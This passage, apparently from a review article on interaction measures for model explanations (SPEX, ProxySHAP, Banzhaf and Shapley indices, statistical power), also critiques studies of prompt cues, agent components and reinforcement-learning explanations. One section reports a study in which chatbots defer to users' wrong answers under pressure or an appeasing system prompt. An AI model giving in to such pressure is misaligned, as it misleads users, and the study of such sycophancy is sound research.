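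Gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, learn such hierarchies well. ProxySPEX runs the model on random combinations of features, trains the trees to predict the output from the combination, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. However, the trees split on one feature at a time, so in a pure XOR, where neither cue has an average effect, splitting on either cue first does not improve the fit. The evidence for hierarchy also comes only from inputs on which SPEX worked.

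The scores from ProxySPEX describe the trees, not the model, and making more model calls doesn't necessarily remove the difference. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, from May 2026, adds a correction. Since the indices are linear, the model's score is the trees' score plus the score of the trees' error. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, computes the trees' score exactly, because each leaf requires some players to be present and others absent, and the scores for such a rule have a simple formula. It estimates the score of the error from the same sample, with an estimator like SHAP-IQ's.

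The correction can make the estimates less accurate. The upper bound on its variance grows as n^(k−1)/m, for groups of k players and m model calls. The paper recommends it for fewer than 30 players, or when m is much larger than n^(k−1), which meant more than 10,000 calls for medium-sized problems in its experiments. On an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 players, the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the scores. Many of the paper's tabular tests explain boosted-tree models, which favours a tree-based method like ProxySHAP, but ProxySHAP also did best on language models, vision models and graph networks.

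Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use a tensor network as another kind of stand-in for the original network. It is a compressed multilinear function of the features, each first passed through a small learned curve. To score a pair, they set the two features on or off and scale all the others by a common factor t. This gives a polynomial in t, where each coefficient is the sum of the pair's contrasts over contexts of one size, and a few values of t are enough to recover the coefficients. If the fitted function is off by at most ε on any coalition, a pair score is off by at most 4ε and a triple by 8ε. They say the method can work poorly when the network saturates or changes regime sharply, so it is a poor match for yes-or-no decisions.

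| Method | Assumption | Model calls | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX | Few large interactions, of five features or fewer | About 20,000 for 100 features | R² up to 20% higher than methods with single features only |
| ProxySPEX | Large interactions have large subsets | About a tenth of SPEX | R² about 15% to 25% higher than single features only |
| ProxySHAP | Trees can learn most of the output | Varied, up to 100,000 in the image-and-text test | Lowest error on 54 datasets, often by orders of magnitude |
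| Tensor network | Nearly multilinear around the input | About 250 for 10 features | Cosine similarity with exact scores 0.99 for single features, 0.64 for pairs, 0.14 for triples |

The tensor-network row comes from a diabetes dataset, and the drop from 0.99 to 0.14 is the most useful result in the table for anyone considering three-way scores. The comparison with regression on the same data is harder to interpret. With 1,000 calls, regression reached a similarity of only 0.63 for pairs, although it should have been almost exact because ten features have just 1,024 coalitions. Its similarity for single features fell slightly between 100 and 1,000 calls. This suggests that the regression scores and the reference scores measured slightly different quantities.

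### Noise in the decisions themselves

If the output is a sampled yes-or-no decision rather than a fixed number such as a logit, each cell of the contrast is a rate with its own sampling error. A rate p from N runs has variance p(1−p)/N, which is 0.25/N at p = 0.5. The contrast adds and subtracts four such rates, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/N = 1/N and its standard error is 1/√N. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

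The main effect of a cue, averaged over the other cue, is (p₁₁ + p₁₀)/2 − (p₀₁ + p₀₀)/2. It uses the same four rates as the interaction but weights each by one half, so its variance is a quarter as large and its standard error is 0.5/√N.

| Runs per cell | Total runs | Standard error of a main effect | Standard error of the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 400 | 5 points | 10 points |
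| 400 | 1,600 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 1 point | 2 points |

Error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interaction needs four times the runs of a main effect of the same size. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 200 runs per cell for a main effect and about 780 for an interaction. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, as one might well expect, it needs 16 times as many runs as the main effect.

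In the African-language experiment, 1,415 cases per cell would give the contrast a standard error of about 2.5 points if the answers were independent. The 19.7-point interaction is about eight times that. The contrasts for the three wordings differed by at most about 6 points, which could easily be noise. On the logit scale, the contrast is 0.80 and the standard error is about 0.12. Logit estimates are much noisier when rates are near 0% or 100%, because one of the outcomes is rare. For example, a rate of 2% from 100 runs is based on two events.

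Using the same questions in all four cells reduces the noise. The experimenter can then compute a contrast for each question, which cancels differences in difficulty, and take the standard error from the spread of these contrasts. If the decision is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, one call per cell replaces the sampling. With many cues, it is more efficient to randomise all of them at once. M runs then put about M/4 in each cell of every pair, so each pair's Banzhaf score has a standard error of at most 2/√M, however many cues there are. For 20 cues, 2,000 runs give a standard error of at most about 4.5 percentage points for each of the 190 pairs, though about nine or ten pairs would pass a 5% significance test even if no cues interacted.

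Noise is worse for summaries that discard the sign, because it biases them upward. If two cues don't interact and the contrast has a standard error of 10 points, the estimate is as often positive as negative, but its absolute value averages about 8 points. Averaging absolute interactions over many such pairs would therefore give a mean strength of about 8 points for a model with no interactions. If the true contrast is 10 points, with the same standard error, the average absolute value is 11.7.

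Variance-based measures have the same bias. The total Sobol index is calculated by redrawing one cue and squaring the change in output. If the model ignores the cue and answers yes at random half the time, two runs differ half the time, and the cue's index comes out at 100% of the variance. One remedy is to split the runs into two independent halves, estimate the contrast in each and multiply the estimates. Because the errors in the two halves are unrelated, the product averages to the true squared contrast.

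### Tests with planted interactions

The most direct way to check a method is to apply it to a model whose interactions are known. Janizek and colleagues did this for integrated Hessians in 2020. They drew 10 independent features and built an outcome from 20 of the 45 possible pairs, with random coefficients. They repeated this for five types of interaction: the product, maximum and minimum of the two features, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum. A three-layer network learned each outcome almost perfectly.

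One study scored a ranking of interactions by destroying the interactions in that order and retraining the network after each step. It multiplied each pair's interaction term in the outcome by random noise, because deleting the two features would also have removed their separate effects. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

The paper is inconsistent about how integrated Hessians compare with other methods. The main text says that they outperform all existing methods on every interaction type, but the figure caption makes an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index, and the appendix says that the two perform equally well. So integrated Hessians beat the plain Hessian and two methods based on a network's internal weights and activations, and tied with the Shapley interaction index.

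Integrated Hessians had a clearer advantage in speed when there were many features. The authors timed each method on 1,000 inputs, using networks with 5, 50 and 500 features. Integrated Hessians were slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better. At 500 features, the Shapley interaction index didn't finish even with only 200 samples, and the authors estimated that it would need 1,000 hours. This comparison predates the estimators above, which use each model call for all pairs.

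A smaller test in the appendix gave less encouraging results for individual inputs. It used five features, with all ten pairs interacting, and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true interactions for each input. Integrated Hessians scored 0.991 and the exact Shapley interaction index 0.992 when the interactions were products, but they scored 0.313 and 0.271 when the interactions were maxima and minima. Averaged over inputs, both methods ranked the pairs perfectly in both cases.

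Part of that failure may come from how the paper defines the true interaction. If it is the value of the whole term, as the paper's description suggests, it includes main effects. For example, the term max(x₁, x₂) equals 2 at the input (1, 2), but its interaction contrast against a baseline of zero is 2 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. A method that measured the interaction correctly would then be scored as having the wrong sign.

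*How does this interaction affect me?* tested its method, Archipelago, on functions of 40 features. Archipelago measures each pair's contrast in only two contexts, one with every other feature present and one with every other feature absent, and averages the squares of the two contrasts. For these functions, that requires computing about 1,600 outputs. The detection score was the AUC, the probability that a truly interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, where 0.5 is chance.

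On a sum of products, Archipelago, integrated Hessians, two-way analysis of variance and both Shapley indices scored 1.0. The other three functions contained interactions that required up to 20 features to take particular values together. On these, Archipelago again scored 1.0, while the other methods that could run scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

The paper acknowledges that these functions suit the two contexts Archipelago uses. With a 20-feature interaction, a pair's contrast is nonzero only when the other 18 features are all in place, which is true of 1 in 262,144 contexts. The exact Shapley interaction score of such a pair in the second function is 2/19, so the exact index would have identified it, and the failure came at least partly from sampling. A different function would reverse the result. If a model acts when at least three of five cues are present, every pair's contrast is zero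 both when all the other cues are absent and when all of them are present, so Archipelago finds no interactions even though the model consists almost entirely of them.

Benchmarks since 2025 have moved to larger models and inputs, usually without planted answers. The ProxySHAP paper has the broadest set, with 54 datasets. It computed exact scores by brute force for up to 25 players and used the structure of trees and graph networks for larger problems. Before ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX had the lowest error with few model calls, and regression had the lowest with many. A plain linear model with interaction terms sometimes beat the tree models, so it is a sensible starting point when there are few cues.

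Kang and colleagues instead used human labels from a question-answering dataset, in which annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf scores did. In one document of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the labels show what a person needs to answer the question, and a model can answer correctly in some other way.

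### Two checks that need no known answer

The simplest check on a real model is to measure the interaction directly. If an estimator reports that two sentences of a long prompt interact strongly, the experimenter can choose a context, write the four prompts that include both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither, and run each enough times to measure the contrast with a small standard error. A fitted model such as ProxySPEX also predicts the four outputs in that context, so its predictions can be compared directly with the measurements. A Shapley-type score is an average over contexts, so checking it requires measuring the contrast in several contexts, sampled with the index's weights.

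Checking the largest estimated interaction requires new runs, because the largest of 190 pairwise estimates has probably been inflated by noise. If no cues interacted and each estimate had a standard error of 4.5 points, the largest would typically be about 13 points in absolute value. New runs of that pair would give an estimate near zero.

The other check is to test how well the formula predicts the model's output on combinations of cues it wasn't fitted to. The analyst runs the model on random combinations and sets some aside. The analyst then fits one formula with only single-cue terms and another that adds pair terms to the remaining combinations, and compares their errors on the ones set aside. Adding terms always fits the training combinations at least as well, so only the errors on the combinations set aside can show whether the pair terms describe the model or its noise. All runs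 of the same combination should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the formula is partly tested on data it has already fitted.

The table gives the best possible R² on new combinations if each cue is on half the time and the outputs have no noise.

| Function | Single-cue terms | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | 89% | 100% |
| XOR of two cues | 0% | 100% |
| At least two of three cues | 75% | 75% |

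In the last row, the cues interact only in a three-way combination, so the pair terms add nothing. A failed check therefore rules out a useful pairwise description, but the cues may still interact. R² will also be much lower when the outputs are yes-or-no. If the true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each combination has one run, even a formula that predicts every rate exactly explains only 0.04/0.25 = 16% of the variance. That 16% is the ceiling for judging how much the pair terms improve the fit.

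The choice of test combinations matters as much. Kang and colleagues tested on 10,000 random combinations per input, and Butler and colleagues on 1,000. Random combinations keep about half of the words, so they don't resemble what a user would send. Butler and colleagues note that ordinary Shapley values can have an R² below zero on this kind of test, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is partly because Shapley values give most weight to combinations that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. An interaction that needs ten particular words would hardly affect the R², because only about one random combination in 1,000 contains all ten. Combinations with only a few parts missing are a better test for an analyst who cares about small edits to a finished prompt.

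Both SPEX papers ran removal tests, using the fitted formula to choose a few features to delete and then measuring how far the model's output moved. The features ProxySPEX chose affected the output over 20% more than those chosen by a formula without interactions.

### How often do the indices disagree?

The benchmarks for Shapley-type estimators mostly compare each estimate with the exact value of the same index, so a near-perfect result is compatible with two indices that contradict each other. How often they do so depends on how much a pair's contrast varies with the context. If it is the same in every context, all the indices agree. At the other extreme, suppose there are ten cues and a pair's contrasts in its 256 contexts are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The weights in the second section then determine how the scores are related:

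| Scores compared | Correlation | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction and Faith-Shap | 0.95 | 10% |
| Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor | 0.79 | 21% |
| Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap | 0.75 | 23% |
| Faith-Shap and Banzhaf | 0.61 | 29% |
| Shapley interaction and Banzhaf | 0.37 | 38% |
| Shapley-Taylor and Banzhaf | 0.29 | 41% |

Real networks are presumably less erratic, since adding one more word rarely changes a pair's contrast completely, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The Banzhaf index differs from the others because it gives almost no weight to the few very small and very large contexts, on which the others depend heavily.

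Some disagreements arise because the scores measure different things. The Archipelago paper compared several methods' most extreme phrase scores with human ratings of how positive the phrases were. Archipelago's own score had a correlation of 0.84 with the ratings, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index, 0.13 for integrated Hessians and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. Human ratings of a phrase reflect its total effect, so they can't show which interaction index is more accurate.

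Checking whether the indices disagree doesn't have to take any more model calls. Butler and colleagues give formulas that convert one set of Fourier coefficients into all the common indices, and ProxySHAP can compute up to ten indices from the same trees. If the indices agree on the sign of a pair's score, the choice of index matters little for that pair. If they disagree, the contrast probably changes sign between contexts, and the four cells are worth running in both a small context and a large one.

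## What have these methods found about prompt cues and agents' decisions?

A user can pressure a chatbot to accept a wrong answer, and the developer's system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, can make the chatbot more or less willing to give in. In January 2026, An and colleagues measured how user pressure and the system prompt combine. They wrote one system prompt that put accuracy first and another that put the user's satisfaction first. In the user's message, they switched four kinds of pressure on or off: orders to obey, belittling remarks, approval that depended on compliance, and insistence that the model accept the user's version of the facts, which they call reality denial.

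That gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of every question. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and three smaller open Qwen3 models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. It measured whether the model chose the correct option and whether it deferred to the user. To test deference, the message also named a wrong option as the user's answer, and another language model judged whether the reply gave in to it.

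### Pressure from the user, permission from the developer

For each model and outcome, An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds = β₀ + β_S·S + Σ β_k·D_k + Σ β_Sk·S·D_k

S is the system prompt and D₁ to D₄ are the pressure cues, each coded −1 or +1, so a cue's effect on the log-odds is twice its coefficient and the interaction contrast is four times the interaction coefficient. The paper doesn't state which system prompt is +1, but it must be the appeasing one, because a negative β_S is interpreted as that prompt lowering accuracy.

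The appeasing prompt lowered accuracy and raised deference in all six models, although the rise in deference was not statistically significant for Qwen3-Max. It multiplied the odds of deference by about five in the open models. Reality denial was the strongest pressure cue overall, multiplying those odds by 3 to 5 in the open models and by about 109 in GPT-5 (a coefficient of 2.34). The effects of the other cues varied by model. For instance, orders to obey raised deference in GPT-5 and the open models but lowered it in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

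The table converts the coefficients for reality denial into its effect on the log-odds of deference under each system prompt.

| Model | Effect under the accuracy prompt | Effect under the appeasing prompt | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.28 | −0.87 | −2.15 |
| Qwen3-Max | +1.62 | −0.64 | −2.26 |
| GPT-5 | +5.21 | +4.16 | −1.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.18 | +1.33 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.94 | +1.49 | +0.55 |
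| Qwen3-8B | +1.87 | +1.30 | −0.57 |

Only the first two contrasts are statistically significant. The Gemini contrast of −2.15 is four times a coefficient of about −0.54, so the coefficient alone makes the interaction look modest. An and colleagues describe the system prompt as suppressing the effect of pressure, but in the fitted model the effect reverses. When a user denied reality, Gemini gave in more if its developer had asked for accuracy, and less if its developer had asked it to please. The main effect of pressure, a coefficient of +0.10, hides these opposite effects by averaging them. Since the effect changes sign, no change of scale could remove this interaction. However, the paper doesn't test the two effects separately, and its explanation, some implicit moderation inside the model, is a guess.

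An and colleagues call the open models' interactions on deference near zero. None is significant, and all the coefficients lie between −0.15 and +0.15, but the significance levels suggest that these estimates are not very precise. Coefficients of 0.14 that are not significant imply a standard error above 0.07. With 30,000 questions in 32 versions, each model would give 960,000 replies, and if it gave in half the time, the standard error would be about 0.002, or at most 0.012 after allowing for the repeated questions. Either the deference test used far fewer questions, or the models almost never (or almost always) gave in. In both cases, the test could easily have missed a contrast of 0.5, so the results only loosely bound the interactions. The African-language experiment had a contrast of 0.80 on the same scale.

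In the same open models, the cues' effects on accuracy were clearly not additive. In Qwen3-14B, reality denial lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.31 under the accuracy prompt and by 1.61 under the appeasing prompt. Anyone claiming that two cues "don't interact" in a model therefore needs to say which outcome they measured.

A larger gap is that the regression includes the interactions between the system prompt and each pressure cue but none between the pressure cues themselves, although all 32 combinations were run. It therefore can't show whether an insult and an order reinforce each other or the second adds nothing. Fitting the six missing interactions would take no new model calls. Leaving them out may also have shifted the reported coefficients, because in a logistic regression, unlike a linear one, omitted terms can affect the others even when the design is balanced.

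### Five components of an agent

Developers often turn a language model into an agent by adding components to its prompt, usually assuming that more components help. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five components: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and reflection, in which the model is asked to evaluate itself after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

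With Llama-3.1-8B, the agent with tools alone scored 0.284, the highest score of any combination, and the agent with all five components scored 0.210. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, tools alone scored 0.369, tools with reflection 0.441 and all five 0.372. The next table, calculated from Liu's 32 scores for each model, gives the change in score from adding each component, either to an agent with only tools or to an agent with the other four.

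| Component | 8B, added to tools alone | 8B, added last | 70B, added to tools alone | 70B, added last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.080 | −0.003 | +0.030 | −0.033 |
| Memory | −0.104 | −0.044 | +0.043 | −0.062 |
| Structured reasoning | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.022 | −0.011 |
| Reflection | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.072 | −0.057 |

Every component hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one when added to tools alone, but every component hurt the larger model when added last. A developer who tested each component by adding it once to the 70B agent with tools would keep all four and score 0.372. One who tested each by removing it once from the full agent would drop all four and score 0.369. Neither would find the combination that scored 0.441. The same kind of reversal appeared in the agent study with two starting conditions.

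Liu concludes that adding components one at a time is unreliable, but the data support a narrower warning against testing each component in one context and then deciding on all of them at once. A developer who adds the best component, tests again and stops when nothing helps would end at tools alone for the 8B model and at tools with reflection for the 70B model, the best available combination for each. Liu's main example of failure is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Liu states that every addition to tools alone lowers accuracy there, so the search stops at 22%. But the paper's own results give 33% for tools with reflection and 43% for tools, reflection and structured reasoning, so the search would have found that last combination, which is the best of all.

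#### The pair scores

Liu reports exact Shapley values for single components. On HotpotQA with the 8B model, tools get +0.177 and planning −0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to −0.003. There are no Shapley interaction indices for pairs, but the 32 scores are enough to calculate them. For tools and reflection, the contrasts in the eight contexts and the four indices are:

| Other components present | 8B | 70B |
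|---|---|---|
| None | −0.075 | +0.094 |
| Planning | −0.071 | −0.015 |
| Memory | +0.031 | +0.034 |
| Reasoning | +0.099 | +0.040 |
| Planning, memory | −0.068 | +0.028 |
| Planning, reasoning | +0.092 | +0.028 |
| Memory, reasoning | +0.028 | −0.070 |
| All three | −0.011 | −0.049 |
| **Shapley interaction** | −0.012 | +0.015 |
| **Shapley-Taylor** | −0.022 | +0.038 |
| **Faith-Shap** | −0.006 | +0.014 |
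| **Banzhaf** | +0.003 | +0.011 |

In the bare agent, the two cues conflict in the smaller model and cooperate in the larger one. Averaged over contexts, their interaction is small in both models, and the indices differ in sign for the 8B model.

Liu reports pair coefficients from a regression, ranging from −0.019 for tools with memory to +0.031 for reasoning with reflection. According to the appendix, the components were coded −1 and +1, in which case each coefficient would have to be multiplied by four to give the pair's average contrast. But averaging the eight contrasts for each of these two pairs gives exactly the reported coefficients, so the components must have been coded 0 and 1, and the coefficients are already Banzhaf interaction scores.

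A sum of single-component effects explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores, which Liu takes as evidence that the interference between components is mostly additive. Tools alone explain 86 of those percentage points. As the paper acknowledges, agents without tools lacked the command for submitting an answer, so they scored close to zero whatever other components they had. The separate effects of the other four components explain 5.5% of the variance, while interactions between pairs explain 2.1% and those among larger groups explain 6.3%. Interactions therefore explain more of the variance than the separate effects of the four components other than tools. The near-zero scores also affect every contrast that involves tools. A component can't do much harm to an agent that already scores 0.04, so if it harms an agent with tools, the component and tools appear to conflict.

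Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.028 in each of the 32 scores would be enough to produce all of the variance attributed to interactions. When Liu repeated some 8B combinations with ten random seeds, their scores had standard deviations of 0.027 to 0.049, though part of that spread may be common to all combinations. In the ten-seed averages, the score for tools alone fell from 0.284 to 0.233. Adding planning, memory or reasoning to tools lowered the score by only 0.006 to 0.018. Adding reflection lowered it by 0.040, the only statistically significant difference of the four. The overall finding was more robust. All ten larger combinations that Liu lists scored below tools alone, six of them significantly before correction for multiple tests, and the full agent scored 0.177.

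The most striking interaction is among tools, reasoning and reflection, with a Möbius coefficient of +0.175. Reasoning and reflection conflict slightly without tools (a contrast of −0.048) and cooperate with them (+0.126). The coefficient is the difference between these two contrasts. Liu presents the interaction as exploratory, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. There are other reasons to doubt it. In the ten-seed averages, the contrast with tools is +0.045 instead of +0.126. If memory is also present, the three-way effect vanishes in the 8B scores, and the 70B scores give −0.054. On GSM8K the effect is about +0.01.

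Liu also tested three versions of the component prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Tools alone beat the full agent in all three, by 3% to 20%, but the ranking of combinations changed a great deal, with rank correlations between 0.14 and 0.49. The order of the components in the prompt mattered too. Liu then replaced the components with meaningless text of the same length, and the agent scored 0.031, against 0.198 with two real components. Liu infers that prompt length doesn't cause the interference. But agents without tools score about 0.031, so the meaningless text seems to have replaced the tools as well. Keeping the tools and adding meaningless text would have been a better test.

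The 70B results come from one seed, and the gap between that model's best combination of components and the full agent was not significant (p = 0.13). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398).

### Single words in a prompt

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) treated 100 randomly chosen adjectives as players. The prompt told the model to answer in a way that fitted the adjectives present. The value function was 1 if the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 if not, and the baseline was the prompt without adjectives. Five models each answered 285 questions, with 200 sampled combinations of adjectives per question. Follow-up experiments on each model's five most influential adjectives brought the total to about 1,425,000 model calls.

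Malmqvist measured an interaction by fixing one adjective in the prompt, recalculating the Shapley value of another, and comparing it with the original value. With two adjectives, the second one's Shapley value is the average of its effect with the first present and its effect with the first absent. Fixing the first in the prompt leaves only the second one's effect with the first present, so the Shapley value changes by half the interaction contrast. With more adjectives, the change is exactly half the Shapley-Taylor score.

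The paper's abstract reports strong interactions in the larger models, with adjectives amplifying, dampening or reversing each other, and a more literal response in the small model phi-3. But the results section gives no interaction values, only correlations across questions. In o3, for example, "academic" tended to help on the questions where "active" and "plain" hurt. This does not show interaction, because two cues whose effects always add can still have opposite effects on different questions. Five adjectives have only 32 combinations, so the follow-up design could have measured every pair's contrast in every context with about 9,000 calls per model. Malmqvist used 142,500.

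The single-word results also look noisy. Malmqvist ranked adjectives by their average absolute measured effect, which is above zero even for a word that does nothing. In phi-3, the ten most influential of the 100 adjectives accounted for 13% of the total effect, compared with the 10% expected if all had equal influence. The model's rankings on two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.002. In Llama-3-70B, the top ten accounted for 29%, so some adjectives probably mattered, but its rankings on the two benchmarks were also unrelated (0.019). The position of the words mattered too. Asking the model to act as an expert with the quality an adjective described reversed the sign of that adjective's effect in more than a third of 25 cases.

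In an earlier study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in ordinary text rather than instructions. They used GPT-2, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which fills in missing ones. They called their measure the Shapley-Taylor index, but calculated the contrast only in the context where every other token is present. The actual index gives this context a weight of 2/(n(n−1)), less than 0.1% for a 50-token sentence. They replaced absent tokens with the padding token, computed the contrast for every word the model could predict, and took the length of the resulting vector. The score therefore has no sign and can't separate synergy from redundancy.

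Interactions weakened as the two tokens got farther apart and as the predicted word got farther from both. At equal distances, tokens that were closer in the sentence's grammatical structure interacted more, especially in BERT. Tokens within the same idiom, such as "break a leg", also interacted more, at all distances in BERT but mostly at longer ones in GPT-2. These patterns are evidence that interaction scores reflect real features of language, though some of each score may come from the model's reaction to padding, which is an unfamiliar input. Later methods such as SPEX look for interactions among several words at once in much longer texts.

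*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) follows interactions between words through supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained model gets further training on example answers for a particular task. It explains the log-odds of the target words as a sum of AND terms, which apply when every word in a set is present, and OR terms, which apply when at least one is. For example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together added 0.41 to the score for "acceleration".

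Within roughly the first 1,000 training steps, fine-tuning mainly removed interactions that looked like noise. These involved many words, were positive about as often as negative, and rarely appeared in a second model. Further training added new interactions of the same kind, and their number rose with the gap between the training and test losses. The study is about word prediction, not choices between actions, but it gives a reason to remeasure the interaction between two cues after any fine-tuning, particularly if that interaction involves many parts of the prompt.

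### Which of these numbers can be compared?

| Study | What replaces an absent cue | Output | Weights over contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Nothing (pressure cues); the accuracy prompt (system prompt) | Log-odds | Roughly equal |
| Liu, pairs | Nothing | F1 score | Equal (Banzhaf) |
| Liu, three-way effect | Nothing | F1 score | Only the context without other components |
| Malmqvist | Nothing | Correct or not | Half of Shapley-Taylor |
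| Singhvi and colleagues | Padding token | Size of the change in all word probabilities | Only the context with every other token |
| Zhang and colleagues | A fixed "no information" embedding | Log-odds, added up over the target words | AND terms resemble Möbius coefficients |

Almost none of these results can be compared directly. An and colleagues' contrasts can be compared with the +0.80 from the African-language experiment, because both are in log-odds and average over equally weighted versions of the prompt. But the outcomes differ, since one study counts any reply that gives in and the other counts switches from a correct answer to the wrong one. Liu's −0.075 and An and colleagues' −2.15 are in different units, and readers can't convert An and colleagues' result to percentage points because the paper doesn't report the regression's intercept. Liu avoids this problem by publishing the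 32 average outcomes, which made most of the calculations above possible.

### Agents trained by reward

Liu measured how well the agent performed, while An and colleagues measured the model's behavior. A cue may affect only the second, since it can change an agent's action without changing the result. This difference has received the most attention in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent observes a state, a list of features like its position and speed, and its policy gives the probability of each action in that state. Many of these agents also have a value network, which predicts the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect to collect from then on.

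Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that Shapley values applied to value networks don't explain an agent's behaviour or performance, though several earlier studies had used them to explain why agents acted as they did. In one of their examples, a small grid, the best move is always north. The agent's vertical position gets a score of −0.5 in the starting corner because states in that row are farther from the goal and have a lower predicted return. But the agent would go north whether or not it knew its position.

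A value network predicts the return an agent will get while acting with full information. Hiding a feature from the network can change this prediction, but it never changes the agent's actions, so scores based on the prediction can't show which features the actions depend on. For example, in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw if the agent also plays perfectly. The predicted return is therefore 0 in every state, and every square gets a score of 0, even the two that show the agent it must block a winning line.

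Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, therefore separate three value functions:

- Behaviour: the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in the coalition. This is the average probability over the states the agent visits in which those features have the same values.
- Outcome: the expected return if the agent acts on that partial knowledge in the state being explained and with full knowledge everywhere else.
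- Prediction: the average predicted return over the visited states that share the known features.

One example is a self-driving car that reads road signs showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The reward is −1 for each turn and +10 for arrival. The tables for this example score the two features separately, but they contain the four cells needed for the interaction contrast, with neither feature known, only direction known, only distance known, and both known.

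| Value function | First junction | Contrast | Second junction | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 4, 9, 9, 9 | −5 |
| Prediction (predicted return) | 8.5, 8, 8, 8 | +0.5 | 8.5, 9, 9, 9 | −0.5 |

At the first junction, the same two features are redundant for the car's behaviour, don't interact in the outcome, and look synergistic in the prediction. The prediction contrast is positive only because either feature alone already lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. The car decides the same way at the second junction, where the prediction contrast is negative.

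The behaviour contrast has the usual weakness of conditional scores, which is that it can be nonzero even when the policy ignores one of the cues. In the states this car visits, "right" always appears with 10 miles and "left" with 2, so any policy that makes these two turns gets a contrast of −0.5, even one that never reads the distance. If we instead assume that a car that never reads the distance turns at random when it can't see the direction, the four cells are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the contrast is 0. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional value function because mixing features from different states can create states that don't exist, but they add that the marginal version would fit easily into the framework. The marginal version, or a test with altered signs, seems better for an engineer who wants to know what the car would do if a sign showed the wrong distance.

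They also prove that behaviour scores for a feature average to zero over the states the agent visits. Pair contrasts average to zero too, because each of their four cells has the same average. A global measure of interaction in an agent's behaviour therefore has to use squares or absolute values, or average over a different set of states.

The exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of features and averaging over all states, so it is feasible only for small problems. Their largest example, a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, has 16 features and about 175,000 states. For larger problems, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the value function for any state and any subset of features, and a second network to turn these estimates into Shapley values. Shapley values for outcomes are the hardest to compute,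 because each combination of a state and a subset defines a slightly different policy whose return must be estimated.

All three papers score only single features. Extending the approach to pairs should be easier than building it was, because the first network already estimates the value of any subset of features. The interaction between two features in a given context can be computed from four of that network's outputs, without further training, although errors in the four estimates would add up.

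## What do the measures show when the things changed are parts of the network?

Researchers can also treat parts of the network as players and ask whether two parts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The formulas stay the same, but some cells of the contrast now come from runs in which researchers overwrite numbers inside the network.

A language model has a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. Both take input from the stream and add their outputs to it. To switch off one of these components, the researcher replaces its output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. A player can also be smaller than a component, such as a direction in the stream, which is a pattern of numbers that the researcher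 subtracts. The prompt stays intact, but the choice of replacement still matters because later layers may never have received such numbers in training.

### Activation patching

Activation patching fills in a component's output from another prompt. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, usually completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The measured output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher also writes an altered prompt with the same wording but three different names, so that no name repeats. There are then two ways to patch a head:

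- Noising: run the clean prompt, but give the head the output it had on the altered prompt. The head's effect is the fall in the logit difference.
- Denoising: run the altered prompt, but give the head its clean output. The head's effect is the rise in the logit difference.

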